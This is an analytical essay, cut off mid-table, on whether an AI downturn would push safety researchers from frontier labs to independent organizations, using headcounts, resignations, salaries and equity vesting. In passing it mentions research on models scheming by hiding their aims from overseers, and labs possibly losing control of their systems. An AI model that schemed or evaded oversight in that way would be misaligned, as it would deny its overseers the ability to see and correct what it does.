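# Would an AI downturn move safety researchers from AI companies to independent organizations?

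## Safety researchers, their employers and the question

AI safety research is the effort to understand, measure and reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as working out why a model behaves as it does or testing whether it could help someone break into a computer network. The rest concerns policy, meaning the rules governments might set for AI companies and the ways outsiders could check that companies follow them. A *safety researcher* is someone who mainly does either kind of work. The term excludes engineers who make models more capable, even those who worry about the risks.

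Many safety researchers work for the companies that build the models. Others work for nonprofits, universities and government institutes, which generally pay less, and people move in both directions. The end of the AI boom could do some good by moving researchers to organizations that can study the companies from outside. Researchers might make that move if AI companies ran short of money, cut staff or saw their shares collapse. But much of those organizations' funding comes from people who grew rich on AI, and it could run out at about the time the layoffs begin.

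### Who employs them

*Frontier labs* are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Several companies described their safety teams in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI developers. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (reading a network's internal workings), safeguards against misuse, and a "frontier red team", which tests the company's models for dangers. OpenAI's list included tests for dangerous capabilities, work on whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answers, and research against scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it.

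The survey form separated immediate product safety, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its restrictions, from longer-range research. In a downturn, managers may find the longer-range research easier to postpone, since a company needs product safety work to sell its product at all, but this is a guess about their priorities.

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit, measure what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. In the fall of 2026 they estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own development work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Other nonprofits do policy research or campaign for regulation.

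University safety researchers usually work in a small group led by one professor. For instance, Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studies the algorithms and theory behind reliable AI. Government institutes do more testing. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the US federal office that tests major companies' unreleased models for security risks. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, is larger. One researcher may work in several of these settings. David Krueger, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, was a founding research director at the British institute, teaches at the University of Montreal and founded the nonprofit Evitable.

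For this question, an *independent organization* is a nonprofit, university group or government institute that does safety work and that no frontier lab owns. The definition excludes private safety companies such as Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, although some people who leave labs will prefer to work for one. It also leaves some cases unclear. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026). No single lab would necessarily own that body, but it would be hard to call it independent of the labs.

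### How many there are

Nobody keeps a register of people working on AI safety. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical total includes 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

The compiler found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites, staff pages, LinkedIn and published work and made an intuitive guess at the number of people in each. For the labs, one approach was to estimate the number of people from a company's research agenda and publications, which could easily miss staff who publish little.

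Most readers who commented on the count thought it was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another, who works on technical safety at a university, pointed out that many academics do such research outside self-described safety organizations, and that Chinese institutes were probably undercounted. A third noticed that each new edition had raised the figures for past years because the compiler kept finding people missed earlier. Extrapolating from that pattern, the commenter suggested that the true number could be 50 to 100% higher than the latest count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers instead of 600. The count is probably still too low overall, although someone at a Cambridge research centre with 25 people on the list thought perhaps only a quarter of them belonged there.

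The same data imply growth of about 21% a year in technical staff and 30% in non-technical staff. If those rates held for another year, there would be roughly 1,400 people in late 2026, but this estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from a rough base.

Newer figures, which cover only the labs, come from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March. They are available second-hand in *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, which reports about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mentat puts about 200 of these people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

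The two counts for OpenAI, 200 and 15, are six months apart and cannot both describe the same group of people. They most likely use different definitions. Olson's method is undisclosed, but a broad definition of "safety" could include staff who police misuse of the product and staff who write company policy, while the 2025 count covered teams doing research full time. The companies could settle the matter but so far have not. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff worked on each safety team, OpenAI and Anthropic named the teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+".

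The large labs employ about 100 to 400 safety researchers, depending on who qualifies. The independent organizations on the 2025 list, excluding the labs and start-ups, have roughly 900 people. If the high figure for the labs is right, they have more than two fifths as many people as the independent field, and even a partial exodus would be a large influx for the organizations receiving it.

### What a hiring contraction is

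A *hiring contraction* is a period in which AI companies cut staff, stop hiring or offer less pay because money is short. These three measures affect different people.

- **Layoffs and hiring freezes.** A layoff puts a researcher on the job market at once. A freeze moves nobody out of a lab, but it closes the door on people who would have joined one, and some of those may end up at a nonprofit without ever having worked in industry.
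- **Falling equity.** *Equity* means shares in the employer, or rights to them, that form part of pay. Employees come to own it in stages by staying, on a schedule called *vesting*. When the share price drops, so does the value of the shares a person would give up by leaving. After a stock market listing there is often also a *lock-up*, a period in which employees may not sell most of their shares and can only watch the price.
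- **Lower new offers.** A lab that still hires may promise less salary or less equity, which makes a rival offer from a nonprofit look better than it did a year before.

The definition specifies "because money is short" because safety researchers often leave labs for other reasons. Some resign on principle. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026), though he was not a safety researcher in the sense used here. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model (Newton, *The AI safety vibe shift*, 2026). Others lose their jobs over alleged misconduct. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information; the three warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise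 concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

Reorganizations are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, with an executive in charge of both research and safety taking over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The headline of Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, leaves the motive unclear, since companies streamline both to save money and because a new executive wants a different structure. A reorganization counts as a contraction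 only if people lose jobs or pay for lack of funds.

Even mass layoffs may not count as an AI downturn. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced plans to cut more than 15,000 people, about a fifth of its staff, and Amazon was also planning large cuts. Both cited higher productivity from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. If a lab replaced safety researchers with AI systems while its revenue kept growing, the researchers would be looking for work, but the lab's shareholders, including those who donate to nonprofits, would be as rich as before. That would be much easier for independent organizations than a crash.

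### The market in December 2026

AI shares dropped sharply in the fall of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, The Next Web, November 2026). One cause, Irwin and colleagues noted at the time, was the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors feared would slow data center construction. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

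In the middle of this, on November 19, Anthropic went public. It sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The listing did not calm the market (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, December 2026), but by December 4 they stood about 45% above it (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, December 2026). Within a month, people holding Anthropic equity could have gone from feeling poor to feeling rich.

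Falling share prices are one part of a hiring contraction. As of early December 2026, no frontier lab is known to have cut safety staff for lack of money, though a small cut could escape notice because the labs do not publish the headcounts. Job listings are another source of evidence, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even there, a freeze on research hiring would be easy to miss, because research is a small part of what the labs advertise. Denain and Hutcheson found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Total openings could therefore hold steady because of sales jobs after research hiring had stopped, or fall steeply while research hiring was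 unaffected. Denain and Hutcheson also caution that one listing can lead to ten hires or to none.

### The hopeful case in five premises

For a downturn to strengthen independent safety research in the way its optimists imagine, five things have to be true.

1. **A contraction pushes safety staff out of the labs, or makes staying less rewarding.** Layoffs do the pushing. Falling equity works through the *pay gap*, which is a year's pay at a lab, equity included, minus a year's pay at an independent organization. As the shares fall, the gap narrows.
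2. **Those who leave choose independent work over other jobs in industry.** They could also join a rival lab, a start-up or a bank. Savings come into it as well. The *wealth effect* is the change in a person's willingness to take lower-paid work that comes from having more or less money put by, and a crash in AI shares shrinks the savings of the very people it is supposed to set free.
3. **Independent employers have money at that moment.** The threat to this is *correlated funding*: donor money that falls together with AI share prices because the donors' wealth is in AI companies.
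4. **They can supervise and equip the newcomers.** *Absorptive capacity* is the number of new people an organization can pay, supervise and equip to do useful work within a given time. Money is part of it. So are experienced managers, computing power and access to the models.
5. **The work done there is independent of the labs.** A researcher who keeps a large holding of a former employer's shares has a *conflict of interest*, a financial or personal tie that could bias someone's judgment of a company. An organization that relies on a lab's donations or goodwill has one too.

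The first four premises determine how many people move. The number is the smaller of *S × q × c* and *K*, where *S* is the number of safety researchers at the labs, *q* is the share who leave because of the contraction, *c* is the share of leavers who want independent work, and *K* is the number of places that independent organizations can fund and supervise. If *S* is Olson's 373 and we assume, for illustration, that a quarter leave and 30% of those want independent work, about 28 people would move, provided *K* is at least 28 when they arrive. That is nearly as many people as METR had in the 2025 count, and would be a real gain for a field this small.

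The fall in AI shares that raises *q* also lowers *K* by reducing what donors can give, which weakens the hopeful case because it treats *K* as fixed. Both effects are likely to be stronger in a deeper fall. A mild slump might make few researchers want to leave the labs, while a severe one might make many want to leave but also force the nonprofits to cut their own staff. The hopeful case therefore depends on either a moderate slump, in which enough researchers want to leave and donors can still pay, or employers whose money comes from outside AI.

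## Why researchers have moved between AI companies and independent organizations so far

Some researchers were already leaving frontier labs for nonprofits before AI shares fell in the fall of 2026, and others were joining the labs. Their reasons matter because some moves made during a downturn would have happened anyway and shouldn't be attributed to it.

### Leaving during the boom

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join the evaluation nonprofit METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a good outcome, but doubted there would be political will for restraint while nobody outside the companies could see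 how fast AI was advancing. He also thought a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He hoped to show at METR that independent checks are possible, which might change the companies' incentives, and he did not mention pay.

Josh Engels also left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) According to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he liked his job at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left because he thought the risks had grown too high, including an alarming chance of AI doing enormous harm within five years. At METR he planned to study why models end up with goals their developers did not intend, and whether existing safeguards are good enough. His case is the most informative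 of the group because he could have moved to another lab, but chose a nonprofit while labs were still competing to hire people like him.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 got far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon was not a safety researcher, but his finances are relevant. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and quit two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher company valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which presumably made the Anthropic equity easier to give up. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he was leaving the industry altogether,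 so he did not go to an independent organization.

Coxon's resignation did not cause every departure in the September 2026 wave, but it did lead to at least one being announced earlier. Benton and Engels had both quit before he did. Benton had meant to explain his decision later and wrote sooner because Coxon resigned.

Other people left DeepMind that summer. Bilal Chughtai resigned, warning that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, as Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* in September. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over DeepMind's contract with the Pentagon, which he thought lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. He had pressed for tighter restrictions for months, Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* in July. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal. If a downturn left a lab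 short of money, it might sign more contracts like that one and lose more people like Turner over ethical objections rather than pay.

Geoffrey Irving made an earlier move of this kind in April 2024, when he joined the UK AI Security Institute after leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks. Few senior technical people worked close to policy, so he expected to have much more influence there than on a lab's safety team. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice. He also felt some relief, because technical safety work at a lab speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer. He thought this tradeoff was often worth making, but had found it uncomfortable day to day.

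Two years later he moved again, this time for family reasons. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and would start a nonprofit there. The nonprofit, Resolution, works on the alignment of AI systems more capable than people. Moves like this are probably common and seldom reported in the news.

### How OpenAI closed two teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

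He then went to Anthropic "to do basically the same job," as Fortune (2024) put it. The magazine suggested that a reputation for safety might help a company recruit, even in a market where experienced researchers reportedly got pay packages of up to $10 million. Sutskever founded his own company. Some of the people who left that year chose independent work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, later founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project, and Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left in October because he wanted more freedom to publish.

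The second closure, of OpenAI's small Mission Alignment team, drew less notice. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote to staff and the public the company's stated mission that advanced AI should benefit everyone. It disbanded the team in February 2026, gave the leader a new title and moved the others to different jobs in the company.

OpenAI was growing fast on both occasions and could easily keep the people whose team it had closed. The researchers who left did so because they were unhappy, and the best known of them went to a competitor. In an industry-wide slump, a company that closed a team would have fewer other jobs for its members, and its rivals would have fewer vacancies. This supports the hopeful case, because a researcher in Leike's position might then find his kind of work only at a nonprofit, provided that nonprofits were still hiring.

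### Moving into a lab

Joe Carlsmith went the other way in November 2025, leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and came to lead a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how badly it could go. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the character and values its Claude models should have. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that this might be the best way for him to help, though he was not confident of it. He thought his background in philosophy suited the task. He also wanted to see up close how labs develop AI, after years of writing about it from a distance.

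Two colleagues from the same research effort, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, also left Open Philanthropy in 2025. Both went to nonprofits, Davidson to Forethought and Finnveden to Redwood Research. Three people are far too few to estimate a rate, but these three went to different kinds of organization despite having similar training and having studied the same questions for years.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of technology it builds will destroy humanity's entire future. He also believed that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was Benton's manager, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone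 within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Stanciuc took this reply as a sign that Hubinger finds the reasons for staying good enough.

So fear of catastrophe is a poor predictor of where researchers work. Benton and Coxon left, Hubinger stayed and Carlsmith joined, though all four held broadly similar views of the risk. They disagree about what someone with those views should do.

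### Where a safety researcher does most good

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, thinks safety researchers should leave AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) addressed an open letter in October to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. Chief executives answer to shareholders and believe they have to beat one another and China. Bengio rejected those justifications and did not expect adequate regulation in time. He also described how, for years, he had believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved, and he clearly suspected that some of his readers were doing the same.

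The letter was partly a recruitment pitch. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. Money was less of a problem, since Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. His interest in recruiting does not make his argument wrong, and he acknowledged its main weakness, that people inside the labs have access to far more information and resources than the public.

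Many of those insiders would answer Bengio by pointing to who would replace them. Benton described former colleagues who feel trapped. They believe that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The concern about replacement is a serious reply, because a safety team that loses its most worried members still has the budget to fill their positions, and the new hires may be slower to object.

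Irving drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In an interview, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked him about safety-minded researchers who work at labs and not in government. He answered that "on the margin they are in fact wrong." He reasoned that the labs already have a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government institute or a nonprofit. He said people tend to think of themselves as the only ones pursuing their particular agenda, when the lab would probably do some of that work without them. He added that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

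A researcher therefore gives up little by leaving if the replacement would be about as able and as willing to raise the alarm. A much more compliant replacement would be a reason to stay, because the lab would lose someone more willing to object, a loss that headcounts do not measure. Neither side has evidence on how replacements compare, and it would be hard to collect because outsiders rarely learn who objected to what.

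Carlsmith's case for working inside AI companies starts from things that labs can do and others mostly cannot. Labs can run alignment research on the most capable models and share the results, demonstrate alarming behavior in those models, set industry norms and strengthen calls for regulation. Carlsmith judged that Anthropic was a net benefit to the world for these reasons, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He did not think his case depended entirely on that judgment, because one person's work can do good inside an organization that does harm. He also argued that several steps a lab could take, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, would help efforts to slow AI down, in reply to those who say such efforts belong outside the companies.

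He undercut this somewhat in a footnote, saying he was wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at great cost to its business. The most valuable things on his list are likely the expensive ones. He also granted that Anthropic might already be absorbing too much of the field's talent, which can lead to groupthink and reluctance to criticize, and said he mostly accepted that he would add to the problem.

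One reader of the post complained that it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the company or campaigning for an international treaty. This is only partly fair. Carlsmith did discuss restraining AI from the outside, and he argued that someone also has to learn how to make the systems safe, since a slowdown is meant to give people time to do that. But he declined to explain what else he might have done with his time, which readers would need to know to judge whether he chose well.

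Much of this dispute is about particular jobs. The document that Anthropic trains Claude on has to be written inside Anthropic, while an independent check of the company has to be done by people it doesn't employ, however honest its staff are. For the large body of research in between, the main consideration is access to models and computing power. When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a lab, but in *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take." He wrote that some work does go most smoothly in a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) or a complete view of a frontier model's internals. But he added that people at labs easily come to believe that this is the only work that matters, and that shared culture and some groupthink lead them to try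 a fairly narrow set of strategies.

The labs' advantage may also be shrinking. IT之家 reported that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models, at the same level as its own employees. If Anthropic keeps the promise, someone in Benton's position will give up less by leaving than he would have a year earlier. But model access does not come with a lab's supply of chips, and the promise covers evaluators, not safety researchers in general.

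### What data on alumni add

The closest thing to a statistical record of these moves covers alumni of fellowships, the short training programs through which many newcomers enter AI safety. Christopher Clay compiled the profiles of 647 alumni of nine such programs. He roughly estimates that 4.5% of them, about 29 people, work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. If so, only a small minority bear out the common worry that safety training supplies the labs with ordinary engineers.

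The 4.5% figure is rough because profiles give only an employer and a job title, and titles at labs are often too vague to show whether someone does safety work. Profiles also don't show why people took their jobs. The figure excludes alumni on the labs' safety teams, who are the people a hiring contraction might release. Most alumni are also early in their careers, while Benton, Irving and Carlsmith had years of experience when they moved.

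There is also a survey of 123 alumni of MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with established researchers as mentors. A survey can collect information about motives, which profiles don't show, but it depends on what people choose to report, and those who have left the field or feel awkward about their employer may be less likely to answer. The sample is also small. If, for example, six of the 123 (5%) had moved from a lab to a nonprofit, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, even if the sample were random. A survey of that size could detect only a huge change in the rate of such moves from one year to the next.

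Neither source follows the same people over time. To test the hopeful case, someone would have to record where a few hundred safety researchers work now and check again after a slump.

### What the motives imply for a downturn

The published reasons come from an unrepresentative group. Someone who resigns on principle has a motive to write about it, and newspapers have a motive to report it, but someone who stays two more years for the shares rarely says so publicly. The record of 2024 to 2026 therefore shows that people leave labs for reasons of conscience or influence while money is plentiful, but money may still influence everyone else's decisions.

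There is little reason to expect lower pay to make more people like Benton and Engels leave, since pay was not keeping them. They objected to the pace of the race and the weakness of outside checks. A downturn might slow the race, because labs with less money would train fewer large models, and some people who would have quit in protest might stay. But it could also increase the pressure to compete, since a company at risk of failing is under more pressure than one with money to spare. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon told Mills. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and researchers may judge this by what their own lab does first.

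Many safety researchers still at AI companies have heard the arguments for leaving and rejected them. A fall in the share price would not affect Hubinger's stated reasons for staying. Carlsmith wrote that if he ever left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work elsewhere. For researchers like these, a layoff would matter much more than a pay cut, because it would remove the option of staying.

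But a layoff would also affect people unlike those who have moved so far. Benton and Engels chose to move to METR because they wanted to do its kind of work. A laid-off team would include people who think the important research happens at frontier labs, and some of them would wait for another lab job. The share of leavers who want independent work (*c* in the earlier formula) is therefore likely to be lower after a layoff than Benton and Engels's example suggests.

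Irving's argument also depends on the lab partly replacing whoever leaves, which the lab may not do when money is short. Suppose a researcher's work is worth 10 units a year at a lab and 8 at a nonprofit. If she moves during a boom and the lab makes up 70% of her work, the field loses 3 units and gains 8, for a net gain of 5. If the lab cuts her job and makes up none of her work, the field loses 10 and gains 8, for a net loss of 2, even though the nonprofit gains just as much.

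## How salary, shares and savings bear on the decision to leave

Money affects the decision most for researchers who would like to work at an independent organization but think they can't afford to. A downturn could change their minds by making the lab job worth less, but it could also leave them poorer and more cautious.

### The pay gap

Such a researcher is better off leaving when

*N* + *M* ≥ *L* + *E*

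with all four quantities in dollars per year before tax:

- *N* is her pay at the independent organization.
- *M* is the money value she puts on independent work, meaning the largest pay cut she would accept to do it instead of her job at the lab. It is negative for someone who prefers the lab's work.
- *L* is her salary at the lab, including any cash bonus.
- *E* is the value of the equity that vests over the coming year.

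Subtracting *N* from both sides gives *M* ≥ *L* + *E* − *N*. The right-hand side is the pay gap, so she leaves if independent work is worth at least that much to her.

Suppose a lab pays a researcher a salary of $400,000 a year, plus $2 million of equity that vests evenly over four years, or $500,000 a year. A nonprofit offers her $350,000 a year, which is $550,000 less than her total pay at the lab. If the lab's shares fall by 60%, the year's equity is worth $200,000 and the gap shrinks to $250,000.

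A researcher who would give up $400,000 a year for independent work stays before the fall and leaves after it. One who would give up $600,000 has probably left already, and one who would give up $100,000 stays either way. The fall therefore changes the decision only for people whose *M* is between $250,000 and $550,000, and nobody knows how many safety researchers are in that range. A resignation shows only that someone's *M* was at least as large as the gap. A survey could provide estimates of *M*, but many respondents would probably overstate what they would sacrifice for a cause.

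The gap also depends on what the nonprofit pays. If the nonprofit offered $150,000 instead of $350,000, the gap would be $750,000 before the fall and still $450,000 after it.

### What employers advertise

The salaries in the example are realistic for the best-paying employers. In 2026 OpenAI advertised a job in agent safety training and evaluations at $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity. Its range for a misalignment research job was $295,000 to $445,000. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* has a base range of $350,000 to $500,000. Google DeepMind's US salaries are lower, at $174,000 to $253,000 in *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* and $262,000 to $365,000 in *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, plus bonuses and equity.

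METR, the evaluation nonprofit, advertised pay of $250,000 to $450,000 in its job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. Job boards carry what look like newer versions of the listing, including *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at about $286,000 to $503,000.

| Employer and job | Base salary | On top of base |
|---|---|---|
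| OpenAI, agent safety training and evaluations | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety research engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus, equity |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff safety scientist | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% target bonus, equity |
| METR, research | $250,000–$450,000, apparently raised to about $286,000–$503,000 | Retirement match, no equity |

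According to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", and the job postings support this. A DeepMind research engineer at the top of the advertised range, with the full target bonus, earns about $291,000 in cash, which is near the bottom of METR's newer range. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ in seniority and the postings give ranges rather than actual salaries. But equity accounts for nearly all of the pay gap between METR and a lab.

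The labs have also been raising salaries. OpenAI advertised a safety oversight job at $380,000 to $500,000 in mid-2026, up from $295,000 to $445,000 in an earlier copy of the listing, *Researcher, Safety Oversight*. Such increases are hard for a nonprofit to match. In a fundraising appeal, METR wrote that it competes directly with labs for staff and that fundraising limits its recruiting, especially given the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies. Smaller nonprofits and most universities and governments probably pay less than METR.

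### How much equity is at stake

The figure of $500,000 of equity a year may be far too low for Anthropic staff. Fore (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that employees' equity was worth about $232 billion at the $83 offer price, or roughly $44 million each. That average includes both *options*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and *restricted stock units*, which are promises of shares once the employee has stayed long enough.

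*Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that employees had options on about 1.77 billion shares, plus stock units for about 1.03 billion more that had not vested by the day of the listing. At $83 a share, those stock units are worth $85 billion, or around $16 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. If they vested evenly over four years, an average employee would receive $4 million a year.

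With *E* at $4 million and the example's salaries, the pay gap is about $4.05 million. A 60% fall in the share price reduces it to $1.65 million, three times the example's original gap of $550,000. The shares would have to lose about 88% of their value to reduce the gap to that amount.

The averages may mislead because a few very large grants could account for much of the total. Anthropic has not published how the awards are divided among employees, and there are no separate figures for safety researchers. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives another estimate in its headline, putting the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. That figure most likely includes share awards at their value when granted, which would leave out the later rise in the share price. If $1.2 million is the total of salary and equity,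 the gap with a $350,000 nonprofit job is $850,000, and a 60% fall in the share price would reduce it to about $370,000.

Lab employees may respond very differently to the same crash. Someone who joined Anthropic early and got a large grant of cheap shares could still lose more than a million dollars a year by moving to an independent organization. For a recent hire with a modest grant, a crash could remove most of the difference in pay.

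### Vesting and lock-ups

Vesting affects when people leave as well as whether they do. Someone with $500,000 of stock vesting in two months would forfeit it by resigning today, so people who have decided to leave will often wait for the vesting date. Jacob Coxon was unusual in not waiting.

A lock-up only delays the sale of shares that people already own, and quitting neither forfeits those shares nor lengthens the wait. At Anthropic, former employees were among those allowed to sell some shares on the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). A researcher with only vested shares could therefore take a job at a nonprofit and sell them later. But she wouldn't know how much money she had until she sold, and many people would want to know that before accepting a large pay cut.

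Fore reported that employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) lists four earlier releases, on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, totaling about 1.3 billion shares. Another 1.7 billion can be sold shortly after the annual results, with further batches over the next year. These totals don't separate employees' shares from other holders'. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

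After the first two selling windows, most rank-and-file employees can sell only through plans that fix their sales in advance, with a 60-day wait before the first sale, according to 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Because of that wait, which is twice the legal minimum, an employee who became nervous about the market could do little about it for two months.

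The share price can change a lot in that time. 虎嗅网 reported a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a close of $106.45 on November 30. A researcher whose grant was worth $2 million at the $83 offer price would have had a pay gap of about $495,000 at the first price and $691,000 at the second. Few people would resign because of a price that might rise by 44% within a week. They would base the decision on the price they expect when their shares vest, so a crash that most employees think is temporary will narrow the gap they expect much less than the market price implies.

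Staff at other labs face different limits on selling their shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a staggered lock-up that runs to mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Google's shares have traded publicly for two decades, so DeepMind staff can generally sell what has vested. OpenAI has yet to list, and its employees depend on company-arranged sales. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in one such sale, 虎嗅网 reported. Many OpenAI staff may therefore have sold shares earlier than their counterparts at Anthropic.

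### When savings pull the other way

The same fall that narrows the pay gap can lower *M* through the wealth effect. A researcher whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares may decide after a crash that she needs the higher salary.

To compare the two forces, suppose that each dollar of savings raises the yearly pay cut she would accept by four cents. That is about what a cautious investor might withdraw from savings each year, though the true figure surely varies from person to person. Let *H* be the value of the vested shares she has not sold. When the price falls by a fraction *f*, the pay gap shrinks by *f* × *E*, and the pay cut she would accept shrinks by 0.04 × *f* × *H*. The fall makes her more likely to leave if

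*E* > 0.04 × *H*, or *H* < 25 × *E*.

The break-even holding doesn't depend on the size of the fall. For someone with $500,000 vesting each year, it is $12.5 million. The narrower pay gap has more influence than the lost savings only if the person holds less than that. The table applies this to a 60% fall for three people who each have $500,000 a year still vesting.

| Employee | Savings before the fall | Pay gap shrinks by | Acceptable pay cut shrinks by | Result |
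|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hire | Little, and no vested shares | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 closer to leaving |
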